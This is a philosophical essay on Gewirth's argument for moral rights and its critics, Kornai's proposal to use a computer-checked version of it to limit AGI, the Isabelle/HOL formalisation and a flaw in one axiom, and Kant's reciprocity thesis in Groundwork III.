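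Golding also suggested that an amoralist need not say anything about rights at all. She can decline to claim a right without saying that other people may do as they like with her. Gewirth had raised the same objection against himself in *Reason and Morality*. He granted that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without words like "ought", but argued that she cannot. Suppose a man is trying to kill the thief, and she can survive only by running away. She must accept "I ought to run", so she must also accept "I ought to be free to run", and therefore "Other people ought not to stop me". Because she regards this as something they owe her, she is already claiming a right.

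The weak point is the move to what other people ought to do. A sailor who ought to reach harbour before a storm needs the storm to hold off, but does not think that it ought to. Gewirth could reply that people, unlike storms, can understand a demand and comply with it. That explains why it makes sense for the thief to address a demand to the man chasing her, but not why she has to when she could run instead.

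### A right that is prudential first and moral later

At step 5 Gewirth calls the thief's right prudential, because she bases it on her own purposes. He says it becomes moral only at step 7, when she extends it to others. Golding said he could not grasp what a prudential right would be. Gewirth replied that philosophers have long talked of what a person prudentially ought to do, and that legal rights show that not every right is moral. A right also does not depend on the other side's agreement, since slaves have claimed rights against masters who recognised none.

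These comparisons help Gewirth less than he thought. A legal right gives other people duties because the law applies to them too, whereas the thief's purposes are hers alone. And slaves who demanded their freedom were surely making a moral claim, which their masters ought to have accepted whether or not it suited the slaves' purposes.

R. M. Hare, an English moral philosopher, made the same point. He argued that saying other people *prudentially* ought to do something must mean that doing it would be in their interest, and leaving the thief alone may well not be in the rival's interest. Bauhn quotes Gewirth's reply that Hare "puts the word 'prudentially' in the wrong place". The thief says, for prudential reasons, that others *ought* to leave her alone, not that they prudentially ought to.

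This correction is fair, and it makes clear that the thief is making a demand on other people for her own benefit. But people can make such demands without believing that anyone has a duty to meet them, as hagglers do at a market. Gewirth needs the thief to believe that others really have this duty, because otherwise there is no right for her to extend to the shopkeeper.

### From one agent's right to everyone's

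Suppose the thief does have to claim a right. She might still say she has it because she is unusually clever, and that the shopkeeper, who is not clever, does not. Gewirth's reply is one of the strongest parts of the argument. If cleverness were her ground, she would have to accept that she would have no right if she were stupid. But stage II was supposed to show that she must claim the right simply as an agent, so she cannot make it depend on anything an agent might lack. Nor can she claim a larger share for being better at getting what she wants, because Gewirth bases the right on having purposes, which does not come in degrees.

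She might instead say that the purposes matter because they are *hers*. E. J. Bond objected that generalising a prudential statement can only produce a prudential principle, and James Sterba argued that under that principle each agent should protect only her own freedom. This is the rational egoist's reply applied to rights.

Beyleveld's *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding* distinguishes two ways of generalising an agent's commitments. If they are *distributively* universal, the thief must defend her own freedom and the shopkeeper his. If they are *collectively* universal, the thief must also treat the shopkeeper's commitment as a requirement on her. Beyleveld calls the distributive claim uncontroversial and the collective claim, which Gewirth needs, "highly contested".

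Bauhn thinks that critics such as Sterba overlook what happens when a prudent agent comes to see herself as an agent in general. Once she claims rights as such an agent, she has to grant them to every other agent. But seeing herself this way could mean wanting for herself the things that every agent needs, which is ordinary foresight, or wanting every agent to have them, which is already something like benevolence. Bauhn's argument from changing purposes supports only the first reading.

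### Williams's objection and Beyleveld's answer

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), criticised an argument modelled on Gewirth's and said that the original failed for the same general reasons. He accepted that if being an agent is enough to give the thief a right, it is enough to give the shopkeeper one, but he denied that the thief has to claim a right at all. She wants her freedom and can rationally tell others not to interfere with it, and the shopkeeper can rationally tell her the same. But one person's reasons for acting are not in themselves reasons for anyone else to act, and wanting her own freedom does not commit the thief to wanting the shopkeeper's.

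Beyleveld (2013), in *Williams' False Dilemma*, agrees that this defeats the argument Williams discussed, but denies that Gewirth made that argument. Beyleveld starts from the principle that anyone pursuing an end *ought* either to take the necessary means to it or to give it up, rather than from what the agent wants, as Williams did. On this view, a person who rejected the principle would not understand what it is to act. To understand herself as an agent, the thief must therefore be committed to defending her freedom, however she feels about it.

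Beyleveld gets from there to the shopkeeper by relying on what he calls the formal principle of universalisation. Under this principle, every agent must treat as her own any commitment that any agent has to accept to understand himself as an agent. The shopkeeper has to accept that he ought to defend his freedom. The thief must therefore treat that commitment as binding on her own conduct, which she cannot do while holding a knife to his throat.

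This principle is collective universality in another form, so the case for it depends on Beyleveld's argument. He argues that the thief and the shopkeeper share a single reason for their commitments, that they are agents, rather than having two similar reasons. Being an agent gives the thief the final say over what happens to her own person, so she must accept that it gives the shopkeeper the final say over his. If she robs him, she imposes her will on something she has accepted is up to him. To the objection that an earthquake could also stop the shopkeeper from defending himself without wronging him, Beyleveld replies that an earthquake has no will to set against his.

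But the thief can accept that the shopkeeper has the final say about whether he ought to defend his freedom, and agree that he should resist her as hard as he can, without accepting that he has any say about what she ought to do. Beyleveld's argument needs the shopkeeper to have that say as well, and the fact that both of them are agents does not obviously give it to him.

Williams also asked why, if wanting her freedom entitles the thief to forbid interference with it, wanting anything else, including the robbery, doesn't entitle her to do the same. Beyleveld has a good answer. The thief could give up the robbery and remain an agent, but as long as she pursues anything at all, she ought to protect what she needs in order to act. The argument therefore covers only those needs.

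Finally, Williams thought that the agent could refuse to make any rule, regarding interference with her freedom as neither permitted nor forbidden and simply not wanting it. Beyleveld replies that this stance would leave her free not to oppose interference, which an agent cannot accept. He concludes that since she must oppose it, she must regard it as forbidden. But a goalkeeper must try to stop every shot, and does not conclude that the other team is forbidden to shoot. Likewise, the agent can be required to oppose interference without others being required to refrain from it.

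Another of Beyleveld's arguments begins from impartiality. If the thief chose to give the shopkeeper's need for freedom the same weight that she must give her own, she would have to grant him a right to it. Beyleveld concludes that the attitude she must already have towards her own need amounts to claiming a right. A parallel case shows why this does not follow. A hungry person ought to get himself lunch, and if he treated his neighbour's hunger exactly like his own, he ought to get his neighbour lunch too. But he need not think, when he is hungry, that his neighbour ought to get lunch for him. His duty to the neighbour came from the assumption of impartiality, which an egoist does not make.

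### White's version for the general reader

White came to think that even very able philosophers had misread Gewirth, partly because Gewirth's book is so technical, and rewrote the argument to address the reader directly as "you". He asks readers to consider only whether they can avoid accepting each claim, not whether it follows deductively from the one before.

White begins by asking whether it is all right for you to breathe, unless there is some special reason against it, and whether it would be all right to resist somebody who tried to stop you. You can hardly say no to either question, and the same goes for resisting a kidnapper. White then argues that if you have a right to resist the kidnapper, the kidnapper has no right to seize you, since otherwise it would be wrong for you to resist. According to White, you have this right only because you are an agent who can use language, so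 all other such agents have it too.

White openly acknowledges how much the argument's last step has to change. Suppose you will freeze to death unless you take his coat, and your best chance of getting it is to kill him without warning. White says that before the last step you are obliged, not merely permitted, to try to kill him, whereas after it killing him is morally impermissible, even though you will still freeze without the coat.

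White's version is much easier to follow than Gewirth's, but the difficulty at stage II remains. Two people who spot the same banknote on the pavement may both reach for it, and neither has a duty to let the other have it. In the same way, it could be all right for you to resist the kidnapper without the kidnapper having any duty to leave you alone. White's inference works only if the kidnapper's "right" would give you a duty to submit. Most readers will agree that kidnapping is wrong, but they probably believed that already, and an amoralist did not.

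White also concedes that the argument does not settle whether young children or animals have rights, because they cannot follow it. He thinks it reasonable to give them more rights the more they resemble agents who can follow it, but he does not claim that anyone who refuses to do so contradicts herself.

### What the thief gets wrong if the argument works

If the argument succeeded, the thief would have to respect the shopkeeper's rights because he is an agent, whether or not he is useful to her. If she robbed him and denied that he had those rights, she would contradict herself, and Hume's knave would make the same mistake.

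She might still accept the principle without being moved to follow it, and Gewirth's remarks about motivation are not consistent. Bauhn quotes an early work in which Gewirth wrote that "Reason of itself moves nothing", and a late one in which he accepted that motivation is internal to reason. On the later view, the principle would move a fully rational thief. But a thief it did not move would only be less than fully rational, and she might be willing to put up with that.

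A lecturer at Pomona College raises a different doubt in course notes. Even a successful proof would show that wrongdoers are inconsistent, and that does not seem to be what makes their actions wrong. If the thief went ahead, the shopkeeper would complain that she had threatened his life and taken his money, and he would be unlikely to mention her inconsistency.

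## A computer-checked version of Gewirth's argument and its use as a limit on AI

Gewirth meant his argument to bind anyone who reasons consistently and acts for a purpose, human or not. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using it to limit what artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do. By AGI he meant systems at least as capable as humans of acting voluntarily for a purpose and of reasoning about consequences. He argued that Gewirth's argument applies to such systems and would compel them to behave morally, provided someone could formally show it is conclusive.

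### Kornai's method of bounds

Kornai began by estimating how reliable a safeguard would have to be. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 10⁸ years. A processor running as fast as physics allows could perform up to 10⁵⁶ operations a year. To be no more dangerous than nature, it could make a catastrophic error at most once in 10⁶⁴ operations. Physicists know even their best-measured constants to only about 12 digits, so Kornai concluded that no physical lock would be good enough. The comparison is loose, because the number of digits in a constant is not a measure of how often a lock fails, but it explains why he turned to mathematics.

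Kornai wanted to bind AGIs to Gewirth's principle in the way that mathematical proofs bind them. No AGI, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. This approach would not require anyone to know what an AGI was trying to maximise or to write a complete list of human values. The principle would not make an AGI work for humanity's benefit, but Kornai hoped it would rule out the worst harms.

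Kornai wanted a formal, computer-checkable proof of Gewirth's argument because he knew that mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes take years to notice them. The argument is also long, at 380 pages in full and 60 in Beyleveld's summary.

### The obstacles Kornai listed

Kornai expected difficulties even if the proof were flawless, because an AGI might not recognise humans as agents, just as people have often denied their opponents' rights by calling them subhuman. He suggested that people could treat one another better, so that a higher intelligence would have more reason to think well of them. He also suggested that designers could build the ability to detect agents deeply into the system, or that somebody might prove that every agent ought to have this ability, though he did not know how such a proof would go.

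Kornai also admitted that contradicting oneself is not very painful. He quoted the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that a person willing to be called irrational can "skip away happily" with his old belief. People deceive themselves all the time, and Kornai thought it very unlikely that anyone could build AGIs that never have conflicting drives.

Other obstacles concern the argument itself. A proof is only as reliable as the logic behind it. A loose coalition of AGIs might deny that there is a single "I" to which the argument applies. Gewirth also wrote as if reasoning took no time, but real agents often must act before they have worked out the consequences.

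### What the computer checked

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The user of a proof assistant supplies definitions, axioms (statements accepted without proof) and a proposed proof, and the program checks that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. Related tools found a model of the argument's axioms, a small imaginary world in which all of them are true, which shows that the axioms do not contradict each other.

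The proof fits on a page. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can verify it in under a second.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combined two kinds of logic. One, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, deals with conditional obligations of the form "given B, A ought to be the case". It can handle duties that arise from breaking another duty, such as a thief's duty to return the money. Such duties cause paradoxes in simpler systems. The other is David Kaplan's logic of words like "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this kind of truth from every speaker's perspective to represent what Gewirth called dialectical necessity. Their version has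 no symbol for believing or accepting a claim.

They defined an agent as an individual who acts on at least one purpose. They left "good", "interferes with" and "freedom and well-being" undefined. The first two are relations between an individual and a state of affairs, and the third is a single property that an individual can have or lack. They defined rights by saying that an individual has a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with her having it.

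The axioms give the undefined terms whatever meaning they have. Besides the rules of the logic, there are nine:

| Subject | Axiom in plain words | Does it carry a disputed step? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Anyone who is an agent from one perspective is an agent from every perspective. | Partly: it assumes that agents count as agents to each other |
| Purposes | Whatever an agent acts for is good for that agent. | Hardly, if "good" only means "worth going after" |
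| Means | If something is good for an individual, so is whatever she needs in order to get it. | Hardly |
| Obligation | If a state of affairs is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is good for some individual from every perspective. | **Yes**: it leads from what is good for her to what ought to be |
| Needs | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. | **Yes**: Regan's Zeke and Joan are counterexamples |
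| Possibility (two axioms) | Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them. | No |
| Room to comply | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be open to happen. | Partly: it extends "ought implies can" |
| Interference | Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not open to happen. | **Yes**: it turns a need into a demand on other people |

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the axioms about agency, obligation, room to comply and interference themselves, because the proof did not go through without them.

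### Where the disputed steps went

Gewirth's critics asked why the thief's need for freedom should give anyone else a duty. In the formal version, the obligation axiom supplies most of the answer. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the resulting obligation "instrumental", which suggests that it serves only the thief's purposes, but their symbol for "ought" doesn't specify whose purposes are at stake. So if the thief's freedom ought to be the case, it ought to be the case for everyone, including a rival who wants to imprison her.

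The interference axiom then lets the proof move from "it ought to be open to me to be free" to "nobody ought to interfere with my freedom". Taken literally, though, it also means that if a storm keeps a sailor from reaching harbour, somebody is interfering with him. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also tried a weaker version, which had to hold only from each speaker's perspective. Their software could neither prove nor disprove the argument with it.

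Fuenmayor and Benzmüller proved two variants of the conclusion. In the weak variant, from 2018, each agent can truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being". The thief and the shopkeeper can each say this without granting the other any right. In the strong variant, which they added in April 2019, it is true from each agent's perspective that *every* agent has the right. From the thief's perspective, the shopkeeper therefore has a right that the thief ought to respect.

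The contested step from one agent's right to everyone's takes almost no extra work here. *Theory GewirthArgument* contains both proofs, and the strong one repeats the weak one nearly line by line, with "any individual" in place of "I". The comments in the file are correct that this generalisation uses no universal moral principle, but it is easy only because the "ought" was impersonal from the start.

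### An axiom that proves too much

The obligation axiom, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller described as the weakest missing premise they could find, is much stronger than they intended. In Carmo and Jones's logic, "given B, A ought to be the case" can be true only if A and B both hold in some situation. The axiom applies this form to every possible state of affairs, with "it is good for her from every perspective" as B. Each possible state of affairs must therefore be good for her from every perspective in at least one situation. But whether something is good from every perspective does not vary between situations, so the axiom implies that everything possible is good for everybody.

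This has absurd results. It is possible for the thief to lack freedom and well-being, so lacking them is good for her, and the remaining steps give her a right to lack them as well as a right to have them. This produces no contradiction because the logic allows conflicting obligations. The published proof relies on the same loophole. The line establishing that something is good for the agent uses the obligation axiom, not the fact that she acts for a purpose. The right therefore belongs to every individual the axioms cover, even one with no purposes.

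Making the axiom a plain conditional repairs it: if something that might or might not happen is good for an individual from every perspective, then it ought to happen. The conclusion still follows, and the proof now needs the premise that the individual acts for a purpose. The philosophical objection remains, because the repaired axiom still leads from what is good for the individual to what ought to happen.

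Isabelle could not have detected this, because every line of the proof follows from the axioms. A person has to compare the axioms with what Gewirth meant. The checking can still be valuable, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say elsewhere that automated reasoning helps expose the assumptions people commit themselves to when they argue. Beyleveld's 60 pages shrank to one largely because claims that he and Gewirth had defended at length became axioms.

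*Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013) presents a computer-checked version of the logician Kurt Gödel's argument that God exists. An atheist can accept that the proof is valid but reject one of its axioms, and an amoralist can do the same with Gewirth's proof.

### Whether the axioms hold of an artificial agent

Kornai thought that any AGI would, by definition, meet Gewirth's starting conditions. He suggested that a machine has the essential features of agency if it can compute nondeterministically, which roughly means that its rules allow more than one next step. But very simple programs can meet that condition without treating anything as good.

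*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a higher philosophical standard for agency, under which an artificial system is an agent only if it can deliberate about goals of its own and evaluate them. Engineers, by contrast, call a system an agent even when its goals come from outside. A delivery robot might steer reliably towards an address without regarding the delivery as worthwhile. One could call the address "good" for the robot simply because the robot steers towards it. The purposes axiom would then be true of the robot, but it would be even harder to see why what is good for the robot ought to happen.

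It is also doubtful that an artificial agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. Kornai compared these needs with the resources and self-protection that AI researchers expect almost any goal-directed system to seek. But a program that has to finish a calculation and then delete itself needs electricity and memory only until it has done so. If another copy could finish the job, it might not need to keep running even that long. Bauhn's point that a prudent agent's purposes may change hardly applies to a system whose goal is fixed.

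*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that some artificial agents may be welfare subjects, which *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) explains as beings that can be benefited or harmed. Even if an AI has well-being, it may not need well-being to reach its goals. Isabelle cannot check whether it does, because the proof leaves "freedom and well-being" undefined. The proof would still be valid if "electricity and memory" replaced that phrase throughout. A system that reasoned this way would grant everyone a right to electricity and memory, which would be of little use to a human who needs food.

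People can interfere with today's systems by switching them off or retraining them. But under the interference axiom, switching off one copy might not count as interference if the system could carry on elsewhere. An AGI powerful enough to worry Kornai might also have little to fear from people, and so little need to demand anything from them. Kornai noted that no system can be completely safe from interference, since a large enough burst of gamma rays could always reset part of its memory, but demanding rights would not protect a system from gamma rays.

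The agency axiom assumes that the recognition problem Kornai worries about is already solved. If a shopkeeper is an agent from his own perspective, the axiom makes him one from the AGI's perspective too. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call this a kind of ability to recognise other agents, but the axiom gives a real system no way to tell agents from things that aren't agents.

### From a theorem to an action

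Even if the axioms were true of an AGI and it could prove the theorem, it could still violate people's rights. A laptop can verify the proof in under a second, but doing so does not make it care about anyone's freedom. Kornai's comparison with squaring the circle fails because that theorem is about what anyone *can* do, while Gewirth's conclusion is about what agents *ought* to do. In Carmo and Jones's logic, something can be obligatory only if it can fail to happen, so a theorem about obligations cannot make it impossible to violate them.

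Designers could build a system that acts only when it can prove the action respects everyone's rights. If that worked, people would be safe because of the design, and the same design would enforce any other axioms someone put in. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller claim no more than this, and they write that they are not defending Gewirth's theory and that the merits of their work do not depend on Kornai's claim. They planned to put their version of the argument into virtual agents and study how the agents behave.

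Kornai hoped that competition would make AGIs obey Gewirth's principle. He wanted a further theorem, that no system of logic can prove more than a certain basic system unless it also proves the principle. AGIs with stronger logic would then have an evolutionary advantage, and these AGIs would accept the principle and restrain the rest. He acknowledged that without this theorem, formalising Gewirth would only help people design AGIs "that will voluntarily submit themselves to ethical reasoning". But even with it, the advantage would go to any AGI that could prove the principle, including one that ignored it. Such an AGI could exploit the ones that obeyed.

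## From freedom to the moral law: Kant's argument and the reciprocity thesis

Unlike Gewirth, who argued from what people need in order to act, Kant argued from the kind of will he thought they must have. By freedom he meant a person's ability to decide what to do without her desires, or anything else in nature, determining her choice, rather than the absence of physical restraint. In his *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), he claimed that a will that is free in this sense and a will under moral laws are one and the same.

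Henry Allison, an American Kant scholar, named this claim the reciprocity thesis. Patten's *The Reciprocity Thesis in Kant and Hegel* defines it as the view that to be free is to be subject to the demands of morality, and to be subject to them is to be free. Kleingeld's *Moral consciousness and the ‘fact of reason’* (2010) points out that this is only a claim about concepts. It could be true even if nobody were free, in which case nobody would be under the moral law either. So Kant had to show both that freedom and moral obligation imply each other and that people are free.

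### Maxims and the formula of universal law

A maxim is the policy a person acts on, including her purpose in acting. In one of Kant's best-known examples, a man who needs money considers borrowing it on a promise he does not intend to keep. His maxim is something like "When I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back".

Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims they can at the same time will to be universal laws. To apply it, a borrower considering a false promise to repay imagines a world in which everybody who needs money makes such promises, and checks whether he can consistently will his own maxim there. He cannot, because nobody in that world would believe him. The formula differs from the Golden Rule in that it does not depend on whether he would enjoy living there.

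Philosophers disagree about what exactly the inconsistency is. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, describes three readings:

- **Logical:** the borrower cannot even make a promise in the imagined world, because promising would have died out.
- **Teleological:** his maxim conflicts with purposes that rational beings have by nature.
- **Practical:** his promise would no longer get him the money.

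The logical reading has trouble ruling out murder, which depends on no convention and would still be possible if everyone did it. The practical reading handles murder better, since a man who killed for money would soon lose the money to someone with the same policy. Olson encodes the practical reading in a formal logic, which captures what the test requires of the borrower but doesn't explain why he has to apply the test.

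Kant called the requirement a categorical imperative, meaning that it binds people whatever they want. "Repay your debts if you want to borrow again" is only a hypothetical imperative, and the borrower can escape it by moving to another town. Kant gave other versions of the categorical imperative, including one about treating humanity as an end. He thought a categorical requirement could come only from a person's own will. If it came from God or society, she would obey because she wanted a reward or approval, and someone who wanted neither could ignore it. Autonomy is the will's property of being a law to itself. A will that takes its law from anywhere else, including the person's desires, is heteronomous.

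The borrower could agree that his maxim fails the test and still wonder why the test should matter to him. In the last part of the book, which scholars call Groundwork III, Kant himself asked why he should subject himself to this law just because he is a rational being.

### The argument of Groundwork III

Allison sets out Kant's main argument in four steps:

1. Some law must govern every will.
2. Laws of nature do not govern a free will.
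3. So a free will must give itself its own law.
4. That law is the moral law.

Kant defends step 1 by arguing that a will is a kind of cause and that a cause must be connected to its effect by a law, so a lawless free will would be absurd. A critic could reply that people sometimes just pick, as a shopper does between two identical tins. But if none of a person's choices followed any principle, she would seem to be twitching rather than deciding. Step 1 is therefore plausible if it means only that a will acts on maxims, but a maxim is a principle that a person acts on, and it need not be a law for everyone.

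Step 2 follows from what Kant means by freedom. Many other philosophers think the borrower acts freely if he does what he wants and nobody forces him, even if natural causes fixed what he wants. Anyone who is satisfied with this kind of freedom need not accept step 2. Saunders (2021), in *Some hope for Kant's Groundwork III*, notes that Kant derided this kind of freedom as the "freedom of a turnspit", a roasting device that turns by itself once wound up.

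Step 3 assumes that a law must come either from nature or from the will itself. Kant would trace God's commands to nature, because they can move the borrower only through his hopes and fears, which belong to nature. Even if the assumption is right, a self-given law could have almost any content. A miser who resolves never to spend more than he must has given himself a law, and he may follow it more strictly than most people follow the moral law.

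The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4, and Kant gives that step very little support. He wrote that calling the will a law to itself "only expresses" the principle of acting on maxims that could be universal laws, but the miser is not trying to make laws for anybody else.

The word "law" also changes meaning between steps 1 and 4. In step 1 it means a regularity without exceptions, like the one by which a dropped stone falls. In step 4 it means a requirement that people can break, as the borrower is about to do. Even if every cause follows an exceptionless law, that does not put anyone under an obligation. Kant connected the two meanings by claiming that a purely rational being would always act morally, so that the moral law describes what it does. Humans have desires that conflict with the moral law, so they experience it as an "ought". But this assumes that a purely rational being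 would act morally, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Saunders quotes Paul Guyer, who called Kant's argument one of philosophy's "most spectacular train wrecks", and Allison, who found "virtual unanimity" among commentators that it fails. Allison nevertheless thought the reciprocity thesis itself was defensible.

### Why Kant does not argue from rationality alone

Allison sees that the egoist's reply defeats a simpler argument that relies on universalizability alone, without freedom. According to that argument, the borrower counts his need as a reason to lie, so he must be willing for everyone in his position to lie. But as the egoist replies, the borrower can grant that others have such a reason without being willing for them to act on it.

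Allison also found that Kant does not argue this way. In a note in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant wrote that the most rational being in the world might work out with great skill which of its desires to satisfy and how, yet never suspect that there is a moral law. If the law were not given to us from within, he added, "no amount of subtle reasoning" would produce it. Tenenbaum, in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III*, calls such creatures Humean beings, because their reason only serves their passions.

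Kant, the best-known defender of the view that reason requires morality, concedes here that an agent could be perfect at choosing means and at fitting its desires together without knowing of any moral requirement. At the opening of *Religion*, he wrote that morality rests on the idea of man as an agent who binds himself to unconditional laws "just because he is free". So his argument needs freedom as an extra premise, which skill at reasoning does not supply.

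### Allison's reconstruction

Allison distinguishes practical freedom from transcendental freedom. A person has practical freedom if she can stand back from her desires and act on principle. When she is hungry, for example, she eats because she treats her hunger as a good enough reason, and she could decide to finish her work first. Transcendental freedom is independence from everything in nature. A person who has it can act on a principle even when doing so serves none of her desires, however general.

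Someone could have practical freedom without transcendental freedom. Suppose nature makes the borrower always aim ultimately at his own happiness. He can still refuse a drink to save money, or give up money to keep a friend, and he can think hard about which matters more. If someone asks why he lies to lenders, he can say that it makes him happier. If they ask why he puts his own happiness first, he can say that nature made him that way. That is a good answer, because he could not have had a different ultimate aim.

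A transcendentally free borrower cannot give that answer. Allison's argument, which Reath (1993) outlines in *Intelligible character and the reciprocity thesis*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent must be able to justify his actions, and therefore the maxims he acts on.
2. He can justify one maxim by a more general one until he reaches a fundamental maxim, such as "I will put my own happiness first".
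3. If he is transcendentally free, he chose that maxim too, so he must be able to justify it as well.
4. He cannot justify it by citing his nature or his desires, because it was up to him whether to act on them.
5. Only a principle that holds for every rational agent, whatever that agent wants, can justify it.
6. The moral law is the only such principle.

This argument is much better than the original. It does not depend on the idea that causes need laws, and it explains why freedom should matter to morality, since a free agent cannot give an answer that a less free one could.

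Allison's argument still takes a good deal for granted. He does not prove that anyone is transcendentally free, since the thesis concerns only what follows if someone is. He also assumes that a fundamental maxim needs a justification. An existentialist could say that no justification is available at that level and that a free person simply has to choose. Then neither the borrower who puts happiness first nor a saint who puts morality first could justify that choice.

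The claim that desires cannot justify a free agent's maxim is also doubtful. A woman with a toothache may be free to ignore the pain, yet the pain is still a good reason to see a dentist. Because she is free, her desire to end the pain does not compel her to go, but that desire may still justify going.

Finally, the moral law has rivals, such as the rational egoist's principle that everyone ought to pursue his own good, whether he wants to or not. This principle applies to every rational agent, just as the moral law does. Kant would say that it rests on a desire for happiness, but the egoist can deny this. Allison could exclude the principle by requiring that a justification be one that other people could share, but the egoist has never agreed to that requirement, and freedom alone does not seem to impose it.

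### Whether a free act can be wrong

If a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing, the borrower does not seem to act freely when he lies. Then no free act could be wrong, and nobody could fairly blame him for lying. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised this objection against Kant in 1888.

The reply is that a person can be under a law without obeying it. Kant describes a villain who recognises the law's authority even while he breaks it. On this view freedom is the ability to act from the moral law, and the borrower still has that ability when he doesn't use it, much as a good driver who runs a red light can still drive. Kant later refused to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the law. As Tenenbaum explains, he thought we learn only from experience that people can choose against it. A perfectly rational being would never choose against the law and would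 be no less free.

This answers the objection but leaves wrongdoing hard to understand, and Kant said that we cannot comprehend how wrongdoing is possible. If the borrower's desires caused the lie, natural causes determined it and he was not free. If his free self chose to lie, his debts and his hungry children seem to be no excuse, because they did not determine the choice. Korsgaard (1989), in *Morality as freedom*, describes the complaint that Kant makes people so responsible that he leaves no room for excuses.

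The reply also means that someone under the moral law might not follow it, though Kant thought that person would have some motive to. He wrote that people take an interest in the law because it holds for them, not the other way round. But he thought it impossible to explain how a mere thought could produce such an interest.

### Acting under the idea of freedom

None of this applies to human beings unless they are free. Kant thought experience could not show that they are, since everything we observe has natural causes. He argued instead that if a being can act only "under the idea of freedom", the laws of freedom hold for it just as if someone had proved it free. His reason was that nobody can knowingly let something outside her own reason determine what she judges. If a juror learned that she thought the defendant guilty only because someone had hypnotised her, she would stop regarding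 the verdict as her own. Kant thought that a person deciding what to do must likewise regard the decision as coming from her own reason.

Korsgaard takes this to be a point about making decisions. In her example, scientists control your mind through a device in your brain. You decide to spend the morning working, and then it occurs to you that they must have programmed that decision. Even knowing this, you still have to make up your mind, and you can do so only as if the choice were yours.

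Tenenbaum doubts that any obligation follows from this. Someone who plays tennis against Roger Federer has to play as if he could win. Suppose a spectator offers him a bet that pays a million dollars if he wins and costs him ten dollars if he loses. If he really believed he could win, he ought to accept, but since he knows he will lose, he can sensibly decline. Likewise, a person who has to choose as if she were free need not accept the obligations she would have if she were free. Tenenbaum thinks that by an "idea" Kant meant an ideal, here the ideal of letting reason alone decide. Beings whose reason can move them by itself are committed to that ideal and so to the moral law, but this leaves open whether we are such beings.

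The argument may also use two senses of "free". Saunders condenses it to three lines: a rational will is free, a free will is under the moral law, and so a rational will is under the moral law. Allison objects that a rational will may be free only in the sense that desires do not cause its choices. It could still choose from what he calls a menu of incentives, all of which come from the senses. Such a will could choose freely between wealth and comfort, but it could never act for the sake of the moral law.

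Saunders replies that a mere possibility is no reason for doubt. Someone might have stolen his fridge, for example, but he has no reason to worry unless there has been a spate of fridge thefts. People seem to act for reasons all the time, in everyday matters as well as moral ones, and he sees little evidence that only desires can move them. This reply can reasonably reassure someone who already believes in moral obligation and fears that the laws of nature leave no room for it. Saunders thinks Kant was writing for such readers. But Saunders also accepts that someone could be a rational agent without being a moral one, and the sensible knave can say that he is such an agent.

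### The circle and the two standpoints

Kant suspected that his argument was circular. We suppose that we are free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then suppose that we are under those laws because we are free. He wrote that freedom and giving oneself laws are both autonomy, so neither can be used to support the other.

Kant's solution was that people can consider themselves from two standpoints. The senses show us only how things appear, and even when we look inward we see only how we appear to ourselves. Appearances follow the laws of nature. Behind them there must be things in themselves, about which we can know nothing more. But a person also finds that she has reason, which forms ideas that go beyond anything the senses could provide. She must therefore regard herself, as a reasoning being, as a member of an "intelligible world" that is independent of natural causes,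 and so as free. If she belonged only to that world, she would always act morally, but she also belongs to the world of the senses, so the moral law is an "ought" for her. Kant argued that the law has authority over her desires because the intelligible world is the basis of the sensible one.

Tenenbaum points out that a step is missing, because reason might form ideas by itself, such as the idea of God, and still be unable to move anyone to act. A being could then belong to the intelligible world as a thinker without having a free will. *Empirical and intelligible character in the critique of pure reason* (Allison, 1989) describes another difficulty. If freedom belongs to a timeless realm, it seems irrelevant to what people do, but if it affects events in time, it conflicts with natural causes. Kant's claim that the intelligible world has authority over the sensible one is also hard to reconcile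 with his view that we know nothing about the intelligible world.

### The fact of reason

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued in the opposite direction, from the moral law to freedom. He still held that there could be no moral law in us without freedom. But he now wrote that we would never be justified in assuming we are free if reason had not already made us think of the moral law.

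Kant's example is a man whose prince orders him, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honest person. The man may not know whether he would be brave enough to refuse, but he must admit that he could. As Kleingeld explains, he judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, so his sense of obligation shows him that he is free. Kant called this awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason". He thought that people neither infer it from anything else nor get it from the senses.

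The example shows less than Kant needs. People have also faced death out of love, pride, or hatred of their prince. If the man can overcome his love of life, that desire does not control him, but he might still need some other desire to overcome it.

Kleingeld denies that the new argument is circular, because it starts only from the man's awareness of an obligation, which at that stage could still be an illusion. She argues that this awareness justifies him in thinking that he is free, and that the reciprocity thesis then shows that the obligation is genuine. The steps are not circular, but if the obligation might be an illusion, so might the freedom he infers from it, and the reciprocity thesis cannot show that either is real.

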